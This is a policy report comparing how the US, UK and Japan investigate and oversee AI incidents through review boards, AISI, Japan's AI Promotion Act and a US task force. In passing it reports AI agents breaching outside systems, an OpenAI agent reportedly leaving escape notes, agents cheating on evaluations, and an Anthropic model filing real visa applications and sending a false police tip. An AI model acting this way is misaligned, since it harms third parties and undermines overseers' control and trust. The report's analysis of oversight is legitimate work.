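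The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from one party. This would fix several of the old board's weaknesses, but the limit on which hacks the new board covers could prevent it from investigating some incidents. It is unclear, for example, whether the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face would qualify as an attack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but, according to Australia's prime minister, did not notify him until 10 September, through a general government inbox. A board restricted to American systems might have no authority to investigate that breach, even though an American company's agents carried it out.

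Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 17 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the root causes of incidents and recommend ways to prevent more of them. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series of tech outages* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers are also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents. Support from both parties may help the bill, but a board inside CISA could again have to examine the agency that houses it.

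A draft bill from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) would have the commerce secretary establish a similar-sounding Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. That board would deal with testing models before release, so it would not fill the same gap.

Establishing either investigation board by law would make it harder to abolish but would not guarantee that it had members. Congress created CISA by law, yet Rosenzweig points out that the agency has lacked a permanent leader since January 2025. A president who disliked Markey's board could decline to nominate members. Both investigation bills were still in committee in late November, and if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

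## The United Kingdom's Central AI Risk Function and AI Security Institute

Britain has two coordinating bodies for AI, both inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Central AI Risk Function keeps a register of AI risks and looks for someone in government to take charge of each one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, often before companies release them. The power to order companies to act stays with existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

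### A central team among many regulators

In March 2023 a government white paper proposed five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. Each regulator would apply them in its own field. The medicines regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medical devices. Some of these regulators have enforcement powers, as Ofcom showed when it acted over the chatbot Grok.

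A general-purpose chatbot may give medical, legal and financial advice, and several regulators, or none, might consider it within their remit. The government accepted in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) that regulators could not manage this "by acting in isolation". DSIT had recruited specialists in risk, data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor AI risks across the economy. They were to look for risks that no regulator covered and judge whether existing measures were working.

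The team has little power over the regulators. The government chose not to legally require them to follow the five principles, at least at first, so that it could adapt the approach. It asked 14 of them to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024, and offered £10 million to help regulators build their expertise.

### How the register works

DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 and started a risk register the same year. The register lists individual risks, with estimates of how likely and how serious each one is, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a second answer on the same site, the minister, Saqib Bhatti, said that the team finds "risk owners" across government. DSIT is responsible for measures that cut across several fields.

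Naming an owner for a risk is useful because a risk that concerns four departments can easily end up with none of them working on it. But the team appears to have no way to make an owner act.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies that use AI, gives an idea of how this kind of scoring works. Officials score a risk's likelihood from 1 (below 5%) to 5 (above 80%) and its impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), then multiply the two. A catastrophe with a 2% chance therefore scores 5, the same as a negligible problem that is almost certain. Officials can add weights to correct for this, and they would need to for a risk such as losing control of an advanced AI system. Ministers have described the central register only in outline, so it is unclear whether it calculates scores the same way.

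### The promise to publish it

In February 2024 the government promised to consult on the register later that year. It said the register would be a "single source of truth" for regulators, departments and outside groups, which implied that outside groups could read it. That same month, Bhatti repeated the commitment to publish it. When an MP then asked how many risks the register contained, the department gave no number and replied that publication would "commence from Spring 2024", according to Parallel Parliament.

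Labour won the general election in July 2024, and the commitment faded. In September the new minister, Feryal Clark, described the register in an answer on Parallel Parliament without mentioning publication. In December a member of the House of Lords asked whether and when the government would introduce the register its predecessor had announced. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public on our understanding of AI risks" (full reply on Parallel Parliament).

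DSIT was still working on the register in March 2025, when it hired the consultancy Frazer-Nash for a seven-week "Risk Register Restructure Study". A contract notice from DSIT (2025) lists the cost as £49,780. By early December 2026, the government had apparently not published the register.

In February 2026, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, gave the most informative answer since then. An MP had asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of the emergencies it prepares for, would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis did not promise that it would, but said DSIT's AI register already included such scenarios, alongside risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. He added that the National Risk Register treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a category for longer-term challenges. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial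 Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

Outsiders therefore know that the register exists, who keeps it and roughly what it covers. They cannot look up how likely the government thinks a loss of control is, which department owns that risk, or what the department has done about it. They also cannot check whether anyone revised the estimate after the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. Some entries, such as those on weapons, presumably need to stay secret. But the National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment, so the government already knows how to publish part of a sensitive document.

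According to the 2026 toolkit, the team's current work includes preparing common risk scenarios and mapping their causes, to help departments decide how to respond. The Government Digital Service "encourages" departments to keep a log of their AI risks and share it with the team (its guidance gets the team's name wrong). So three years after the team began, even government departments don't have to send it information.

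### Risks without incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2024 that nobody in government was keeping a proper record of AI incidents. In the centre's paper *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014. DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of them. Some regulators would collect reports in their own fields, but these were unlikely to cover new kinds of harm from frontier models, so the government risked learning about those from the news.

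The paper made three recommendations, and none appears to have been fully adopted by late 2026:

- Create a system for reporting incidents in the government's own use of AI, for instance by extending an existing scheme under which public bodies disclose the algorithms they use. The 2026 toolkit comes closest. It tells officials to learn from past incidents, but the logs it wants them to share are of risks.
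- Ask regulators and outside experts where the most worrying gaps are. DSIT had already promised in February 2024 to review gaps in regulators' powers. Since then, the most visible work on gaps has come from parliamentary committees.
- Give DSIT staff the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database. There is no public sign of a pilot.

In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of compulsory incident reporting as one of ten "critical gaps" in British AI policy (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

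Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because companies and public bodies report attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would go further. It would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and some IT companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This would probably cover an AI agent's attack on a hospital, but would be much less useful for an incident that stayed inside an AI company, such as the escape notes that an OpenAI agent reportedly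 left.

Government services are not yet covered either. The government promised only to review whether to cover them, even though the Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered an attack that Burnham suspected was carried out with AI tools.

### What the AI Security Institute does

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an October 2026 speech that it has over a hundred technical experts. Its access to unreleased models dates back to Sunak's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to share their most powerful models with governments for testing.

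The institute concentrates on large-scale risks, including cyberattacks, and its testers try to get models to bypass their own safeguards. Citing DSIT's annual report, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the testers have found "dozens of vulnerabilities" before release. It would be more useful to know how many of these the companies fixed.

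The best evidence that companies took notice is still what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in September 2025 about the weaknesses British and American testers had found. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but they had no obvious reason to invent flaws in their own products.

Much of the institute's influence doesn't depend on early access. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for testing models. Peter Wallich, formerly the UK institute's senior AI risk manager, says that training he developed there with a colleague has reached over 400 civil servants. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan told MPs that the institute often talks to Ofcom, so it can pass on what it knows about unreleased models to a regulator that has enforcement powers.

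In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich explains that tests miss some risks because they appear only once companies and government agencies are using a system, and that testing tends to lag behind deployment. Slow security clearance and rigid promotion structures make it harder to recruit and keep the people who could help testing catch up.

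In July 2026 a Commons committee asked to meet the AI Security Institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and got no definite answer for almost two months. The institute then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, sent the institute's director a sharp letter (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*), and the institute gave evidence in October. Annoying these MPs was unwise, because a body without legal powers relies on other people to argue for it, and they were the most likely to do so.

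### What happens when a company says no

In 2024 MPs reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley Park. They called on the next government to name any company that had refused access (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

A more serious dispute arose in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter explanation, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly,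 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The White House reversed its position after 17 days, and developers could again give Britain early access without upsetting the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The White House had only made a request, and Britain's access also depended on requests. When the two conflicted, the companies complied with the government that had more power over them.

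If appeals to the company, ministers and the public all fail, AISI can still test the model once it is on sale. But testing then comes too late for the main benefit of early testing, which is letting the company fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Seventeen days could easily cover the whole period between a model's completion and its release.

The Commons committee acknowledged that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still create a legal right to test these models by making testing a condition of selling them in Britain. Under such a rule, OpenAI or Anthropic could have obeyed the White House only by releasing the model late in Britain. That would have given the companies a commercial reason to settle the dispute, although the delay would also have hurt British customers. The rule would be of little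 use against a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help set requirements for private companies that test AI. Britain's national accreditation service could then certify the companies that meet them, and public bodies buying AI for critical infrastructure would choose from a list of approved testers. AI companies might well cooperate to win government contracts. Ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit.

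### The argument over an AI bill

British governments have promised AI legislation for years without passing any. In February 2024 the Conservatives accepted that the few companies building the most capable models would eventually need binding rules. They also argued that acting before they understood the risks could sacrifice some of the technology's benefits and leave the country unable to adapt. Labour began drafting a bill on frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

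In May 2026, when an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough, a minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief). In June, when the House of Lords debated a private member's bill on AI regulation, the government promoted its own "regulating for growth" bill, which would create "sandboxes" where businesses can try out new products under supervision (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

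Pressure for regulation grew in September, when speakers at an event in Parliament called for developers of advanced AI to need a licence and for AISI to have a basis in law (Figueiredo, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, 2026). A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted the regulator to have "the teeth to ensure enforcement" (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

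The Joint Committee on Human Rights was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. It found that powerful developers could pass legal liability to the businesses and public bodies using their products, even though these users are often less able to prevent harm. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also concluded that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". This is a serious criticism of the Central AI Risk Function and the other arrangements of 2024, which the government had created largely to coordinate regulators.

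The Commons committee that reported in November focused more on frontier models. It called AISI's work "invaluable", but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last problem is the hardest to solve with better relations, because even if AISI had full access and told the company about an alarming finding, the company could still release the model. The committee wanted the government to have the power to restrict or halt a release, and developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm.

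The government's most direct reply came from Burnham on 30 November, at a hearing before the chairs of the Commons committees. The day before, AISI's two directors had warned him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed how uncertain they were. Burnham read parts of the letter aloud, published it, and named the institute as one of the reasons he was speaking out. This is better evidence of the institute's influence than anything available on its dealings with companies, though Burnham said he had also listened to AI companies and other leaders.

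Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement:

- people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

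Britain will seek agreement on them as a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, during its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. A dedicated British law would follow, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for this order. In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued that no country can protect itself alone when developers distribute capable models openly. But he also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and his own historical example supports doing so sooner. He said that Britain's early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833 to enforce them. AISI has expert inspectors, but there is no law for them to enforce.

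Burnham told MPs that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction, but his plan depends on negotiations that have barely begun. They will include the United States, which had cut off the institute's early access two months earlier. For now, Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, which they can decline. The latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

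## Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters

The AI Strategic Headquarters is a committee of Japan's whole cabinet, chaired by the prime minister. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 provided for it, and the government set it up on 1 September that year. It drafts the national plan for AI and coordinates the ministries, but it cannot fine a company or order it to do anything. The Act also lets the government investigate harm from AI and advise the companies involved. In November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would add compulsory reporting, orders and penalties, partly because some companies had declined to cooperate with its investigations.

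### What the Act requires

Article 7 is the only one of the Act's 28 articles that really places a duty on companies, according to the law firm One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026). Under it, any business that develops, provides or uses AI "must cooperate" with government measures (official English text, Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025).

The Act uses "endeavor to", a common formula in Japanese law for duties that nobody can enforce, for universities and research institutes but not for businesses, so its drafters apparently meant companies to have a firmer duty. Some commentators describe a weaker one. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, from the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says businesses must only "endeavor to cooperate". The difference has little practical effect, because no article sets a penalty for refusing.

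Article 16 covers investigations. The government collects information on AI, analyses cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and works out how to respond. It can then give companies guidance and advice, provide information and take "other necessary measures". The article contains no procedure for demanding documents or testimony.

Article 16 may also come into play too late. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a member of a government working group pointed out that the article assumes an infringement has already happened, and asked whether officials should be able to request reports when there is only a risk of one. On that reading, a near-miss at an AI company would not count as a case for the government to analyse.

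Article 25 allows the headquarters to request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and other public bodies. If it finds this "particularly necessary", it may also ask anyone else for help, including companies. The article specifies no consequence for refusing.

### What a committee of ministers can do

The prime minister leads the headquarters, with the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies. Every other minister is a member. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister on issues that involve several ministries, does the daily work.

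The same ministers sit in the headquarters and the cabinet, which makes it easier to get the rest of government to act. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, and the prime minister takes it to the cabinet for approval. By then, the plan should already have the support of the ministers who must carry it out. Britain's Central AI Risk Function has to look for risk owners across government, whereas in Japan all the likely owners are members of the headquarters, and the prime minister can dismiss them.

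Some members also have powers that the headquarters lacks. For instance, the Justice and Communications Ministries deal with laws that carry penalties. A small agency would have to persuade these ministries from outside.

Japan has moved faster than Britain, which still has no AI law. The Japanese government adopted its first basic plan in December 2025 and published a draft revision about six months later. The revision was a response to the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and to advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July 2026, which commits the government to keeping the AI Promotion Act under constant review. A working group on changing the law first met on 28 October and had the outline of a bill within a month.

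It is hard to know how much of this speed comes from the structure. Bird & Bird's *Japan's AI Governance* (2025) noted that Sanae Takaichi, the prime minister, had identified AI as a critical technology before taking office. A less interested leader might achieve little as chair of the same committee. Ministers also have no time to read incident reports or test models, so the quality of that work depends on their staff.

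The official tasks the Act gives the headquarters are all about promoting AI, and even the Article 16 studies are supposed to contribute to that goal. The ministers who want Japanese companies to use more AI are therefore also responsible for finding out what harm it does. They won't necessarily ignore evidence of harm, but they have more reason to than an independent investigator would.

### The guidelines and studies so far

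In December 2025 the headquarters adopted guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI, as Article 13 of the Act requires. The communications ministry (MIC) and the economy ministry (METI) publish longer guidelines for businesses, which they updated in March 2026. Members of the ministries' expert panels wanted concrete examples of the risks from AI agents and from AI that controls physical machines, according to MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026). They also wanted to balance added detail against length, because small businesses and local governments have to be able to use the guidelines.

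None of this is binding, but One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to ignore it, because the guidelines fill the gaps in the Act and set the practical standard of conduct.

The government has published less about actual harm. In September 2025, alongside a draft outline of the basic plan, it released studies of deepfake pornography and of AI in recruitment and personnel management. Officials had commissioned both studies before the headquarters existed. Bird & Bird reported that more would follow, including one on violations of people's rights. Nothing published under Article 16 appears comparable to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft.

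### The request to X about Grok

In January 2026, people were using Grok, an AI service from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. Many of these images spread on Musk's social network, X, where Grok is available. On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, announced that the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve its safeguards and curb the images.

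The Cabinet Office wanted "immediate" improvements, but press reports mention no deadline. X had not responded by that Friday, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Onoda said that if the situation did not improve, the government would promptly examine every option, "including legal measures". Bernama reported that the Cabinet Office might issue guidance under the AI Promotion Act. Guidance was the next step available under the Act, and stronger measures would have required a different law or a new one.

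By then xAI had already announced, late on 14 January, that it had taken steps to stop users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing (The Star, *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images*, 2026). The Cabinet Office may have contacted X privately before that announcement. But several governments were investigating X, and Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok (Invezz, *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide*, 2026), so there is little reason to give Japan's request much of the credit for the change.

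The Cabinet Office tried to work out possible steps with the Justice Ministry, the National Police Agency and the Communications Ministry. Invezz reported that policymakers discussed educating users and making AI services label altered images. These ideas might help in the long run but would not have removed any images that week. It is unclear whether X replied or whether the Cabinet Office later issued formal guidance. Britain's Ofcom, by contrast, could investigate X and potentially fine it.

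The case is a fair test of the Act because the harm was obvious and the request came from a senior minister. Onoda's seniority helped bring in other ministries, but an American company still did not answer the request promptly.

### Can the government name companies?

The Act is often described as letting the government publish the names of companies that behave badly. If it did, this might partly make up for the lack of fines.

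In January 2025, before the bill reached parliament, officials told reporters that they planned to let the government investigate malicious uses of AI that existing laws could not deal with, such as some crimes and human rights violations. The government would advise the company involved directly and could then publish its name. Jiji Press' *Japan to Disclose Names of Malicious AI Biz* was an early report of the plan. Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, later cited Japanese news outlets for the view that the government would probably have this authority, and described it as a "name and shame" mechanism. Officials had described malicious uses of AI, but the think tank wrote of "non-compliant businesses", which could include a company that merely ignored advice.

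The Act that parliament passed does not mention publishing names. An official English summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, confusingly lists "guidance, advice and announcement". In place of "announcement", the Japanese version in the same document uses the term for providing information, as does Article 16.

The phrase "other necessary measures" in Article 16 may still be broad enough to include publicly naming a company, and a minister hardly needs special authority to mention one at a press conference, as Onoda did with X. But the Act has no criteria for naming a company and no procedure for the company to respond first. Without these, officials might hesitate to name one, and companies cannot easily tell what would get them named.

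Onoda's announcement comes closest to an example, though it told people little that was new about Grok. The government had a better opportunity in November 2026, when the working group's draft conclusions stated that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16. The draft did not name the companies or identify the investigations, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). If the government would not name uncooperative companies, others had little reason to fear being named. It may have had good reasons for withholding the names, such as a promise of confidentiality, but the draft gave none.

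### The case for a law without penalties

Japan's officials thought slow adoption of AI was at least as serious a problem as its risks. The government's summary of the Act starts from the premise that Japan is behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens are worried about the technology. Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford University ranking that put Japan twelfth for private investment in AI. Jiji Press reported that an official expert panel warned in December 2024 that excessive regulation could hold back innovation, and wanted legal rules only where companies were unlikely to act voluntarily. The panel also wanted a law that would let the government seek information from companies at home and abroad.

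Another argument for guidelines is that they can be revised quickly. Lawmakers can take years to amend a statute, while the ministries revised their business guidelines in March 2025 and again a year later. The Future of Privacy Forum links this to a Japanese policy of "agile governance", based on the idea that fixed rules for a fast-moving technology soon become obsolete.

The Act was meant to work alongside criminal law and industry-specific laws, many of which carry penalties. Fraud committed with a chatbot, for example, is still a crime. The AI Strategy Council's summary, *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要*, recommended combining such laws with guidelines and continuing to study what future risks might require. The Act also includes a review clause, so its supporters can argue that adding penalties in 2026 would be the next stage of the plan rather than an admission that the first stage failed.

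Japanese companies care a great deal about their reputations, so the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the prospect of public criticism may be a powerful deterrent even without fines.

### Where the design fell short

The argument from business culture is obviously weakened by the fact that the best-known frontier developers are not Japanese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reputations to protect in Japan, but their most important customers, investors and regulators are elsewhere. X's silence in January is only one case, and Musk's companies may not be typical. The unnamed companies that declined to cooperate are further evidence that goodwill was not always enough.

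Relying on existing laws also leaves a gap. Members of the 2026 working group observed that industry laws mostly regulate the use of AI, so nothing covers a company while it is building a model and experimenting with it. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face began during such an experiment, a test inside OpenAI. Criminal law might apply once an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, but it would not require a developer to tell the government about an agent it caught trying to escape its systems.

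One member of the group thought that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not others, and that it might be time to require some disclosures by law. Other members urged restraint. They did not want an AI law to deal with every risk, and worried that companies would become timid if they could not tell whether a rule applied to them.

### The move towards penalties

The working group's draft conclusions of 18 November 2026 kept most of the existing approach. They rejected general regulation of AI development and use. They proposed legal duties only for providers of highly capable models that could seriously disrupt society, whether through misuse in cyberattacks or terrorism or through unexpected behaviour. These providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand further information, recommend changes and, if necessary, order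 them.

A company would face a penalty for withholding a report or disobeying the government, but not simply for building an unsafe model. The draft calls this an "indirect" penalty. It would give officials the power to gather information, which they lack now, and a way to act on what they find. It would also preserve some of the old relationship, since a company that responds to the first request would not be penalized.

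The rules would apply to foreign services with a certain amount of use in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI developer, had told the group that if foreign services were exempt, the burden would fall unfairly on companies that take precautions in Japan. Enforcing an order against a company with few staff or assets in the country could still be difficult.

Foreign developers disagreed about what the rules should require. Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported compulsory incident reports, along with risk reports every six months. It wanted one evaluation and one report to meet several countries' requirements. Google opposed pre-release duties and wanted incident reporting to focus on cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. Google's version would be cheaper to comply with, but it would leave out near-misses.

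On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill along the working group's lines that would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The maximum fine would be 100 million yen (about $628,000), the maximum prison term would be a year, and officials would be able to inspect companies' premises, according to Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026). That fine would hardly trouble OpenAI or Google, so the inspections and the risk of prison would probably matter more to them. The government wants to finalise the bill soon and submit it to parliament.

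## The US Super Intelligence Force and the federal testing centre

In autumn 2026, the US government relied on voluntary arrangements, while Japan was drafting penalties for companies that ignore its AI officials. Six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September. In October President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, and three agencies published guidance on handling and reporting incidents. The government already had a centre for testing AI models at NIST, the federal standards agency, but neither the centre nor the task force can give companies orders.

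Federal agencies have mostly stopped using the term "AI", which can make official documents on this subject confusing. At the end of September, Trump issued an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence" across the government, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, but federal agencies now apply "super intelligence", or SI, to ordinary AI as well, including a model that fills in forms. A search of federal websites for only one of the terms will miss part of the record.

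### The testing centre at NIST

The Biden administration founded the testing centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under all three names, its basic method has been to test models with their developers' agreement.

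OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. The centre extended the arrangement to five developers in 2026, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations. That is a lot for a small office, but the number doesn't show how often an evaluation led a developer to fix something.

The centre's official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, calls it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It assesses foreign models and looks for backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider influence a system. Its researchers have also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, as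 OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face hack.

The centre needs an agreement only for models it cannot otherwise obtain. The Chinese company Z.ai let anyone download the weights of GLM-5.2 when it released the model in June 2026, so the centre could assess the model without Z.ai's help. The centre can test an unreleased American model only if the developer provides it.

Trump signed an executive order on access to models in June 2026. By August a review process was running. It was still officially voluntary, but companies were evidently taking part, since in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for US reviews before giving models to British testers.

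Besides testing models, the centre represents American interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This role may make companies more willing to trust it with unreleased models. But a finding that an American model is dangerous would help foreign officials who want binding rules, such as those drafting Japan's bill, so the centre has some reason to play down its results. Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters has a similar conflict of interest.

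The description does not mention collecting reports of incidents. In October 2026 the centre took on part of that job anyway.

### The accord of September 2026

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, according to *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, a Council on Foreign Relations assessment by Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA).

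Besides the internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, the signers promised protections against "unintended system access", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This promise is the most relevant to the Hugging Face hack. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the package as four layers of controls and audits, and reports that the signers left open the possibility of making it law later.

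Microsoft and Amazon were not among the six signatories, so the White House cannot hold them to the accord. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they are among the companies the accord would most need to cover.

The accord also encourages AI companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Nguyen considers this an important concession by Trump, who had suggested a couple of weeks earlier that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely. Competitors that agree on common standards can face antitrust problems, so an invitation from the president to set them may be valuable to the companies.

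In the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) was less impressed, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the event where they promised to behave well, the companies also got Trump's support for a rapid expansion of data centres, which they badly want and many local communities oppose.

The audits amount to self-policing, since the auditors answer to the company that hires them. They could still improve safety, because directors who have read an alarming audit could not easily claim ignorance later. But the government may not learn what the auditors find.

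### Who leads the task force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is the government's main effort to put the accord into practice, according to Nguyen. Its four leaders are:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord.
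- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who is in charge of designing the system for companies to report incidents.
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).
- Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency responsible for the federal workforce.

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This may be the task force's biggest advantage, because Clayton can bring a disagreement straight to the president, whereas Britain's Central AI Risk Function has to persuade other departments to take charge of a risk.

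None of the task force's four leaders runs NIST or CISA, the civilian agencies that have done much of the practical work on AI incidents. The task force can ask both agencies for help. Its leaders know more about intelligence, defence, finance and hiring than about testing models, so they will depend heavily on other people's expertise.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Stan reported that this gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, so it should finish around 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, biosecurity and the control of models. Trump promised that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and companies that run critical infrastructure. The members did not take up new laws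 or rules at the meeting, though they have time to do so before the charter's deadline.

The task force has no enforcement powers, but Ferguson, a vice chair, is also at the FTC, which by October had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a separate inquiry. Companies will probably answer the task force's questions faster because of this, though they may also be more careful about what they put in writing.

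The Federal Aviation Administration dealt with a similar problem by handing pilots' reports to NASA. The White House does not appear to have announced any comparable separation between the task force and the FTC.

### Twenty visa applications and a false police tip

The task force did not yet have a charter when its first case arose. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications on a live US government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives a clear account of the incident.

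Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form on the State Department's website, once in May and again in August. The department processed none of the applications, which were incomplete, and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

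Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that the company took about two months to detect and report the tip.

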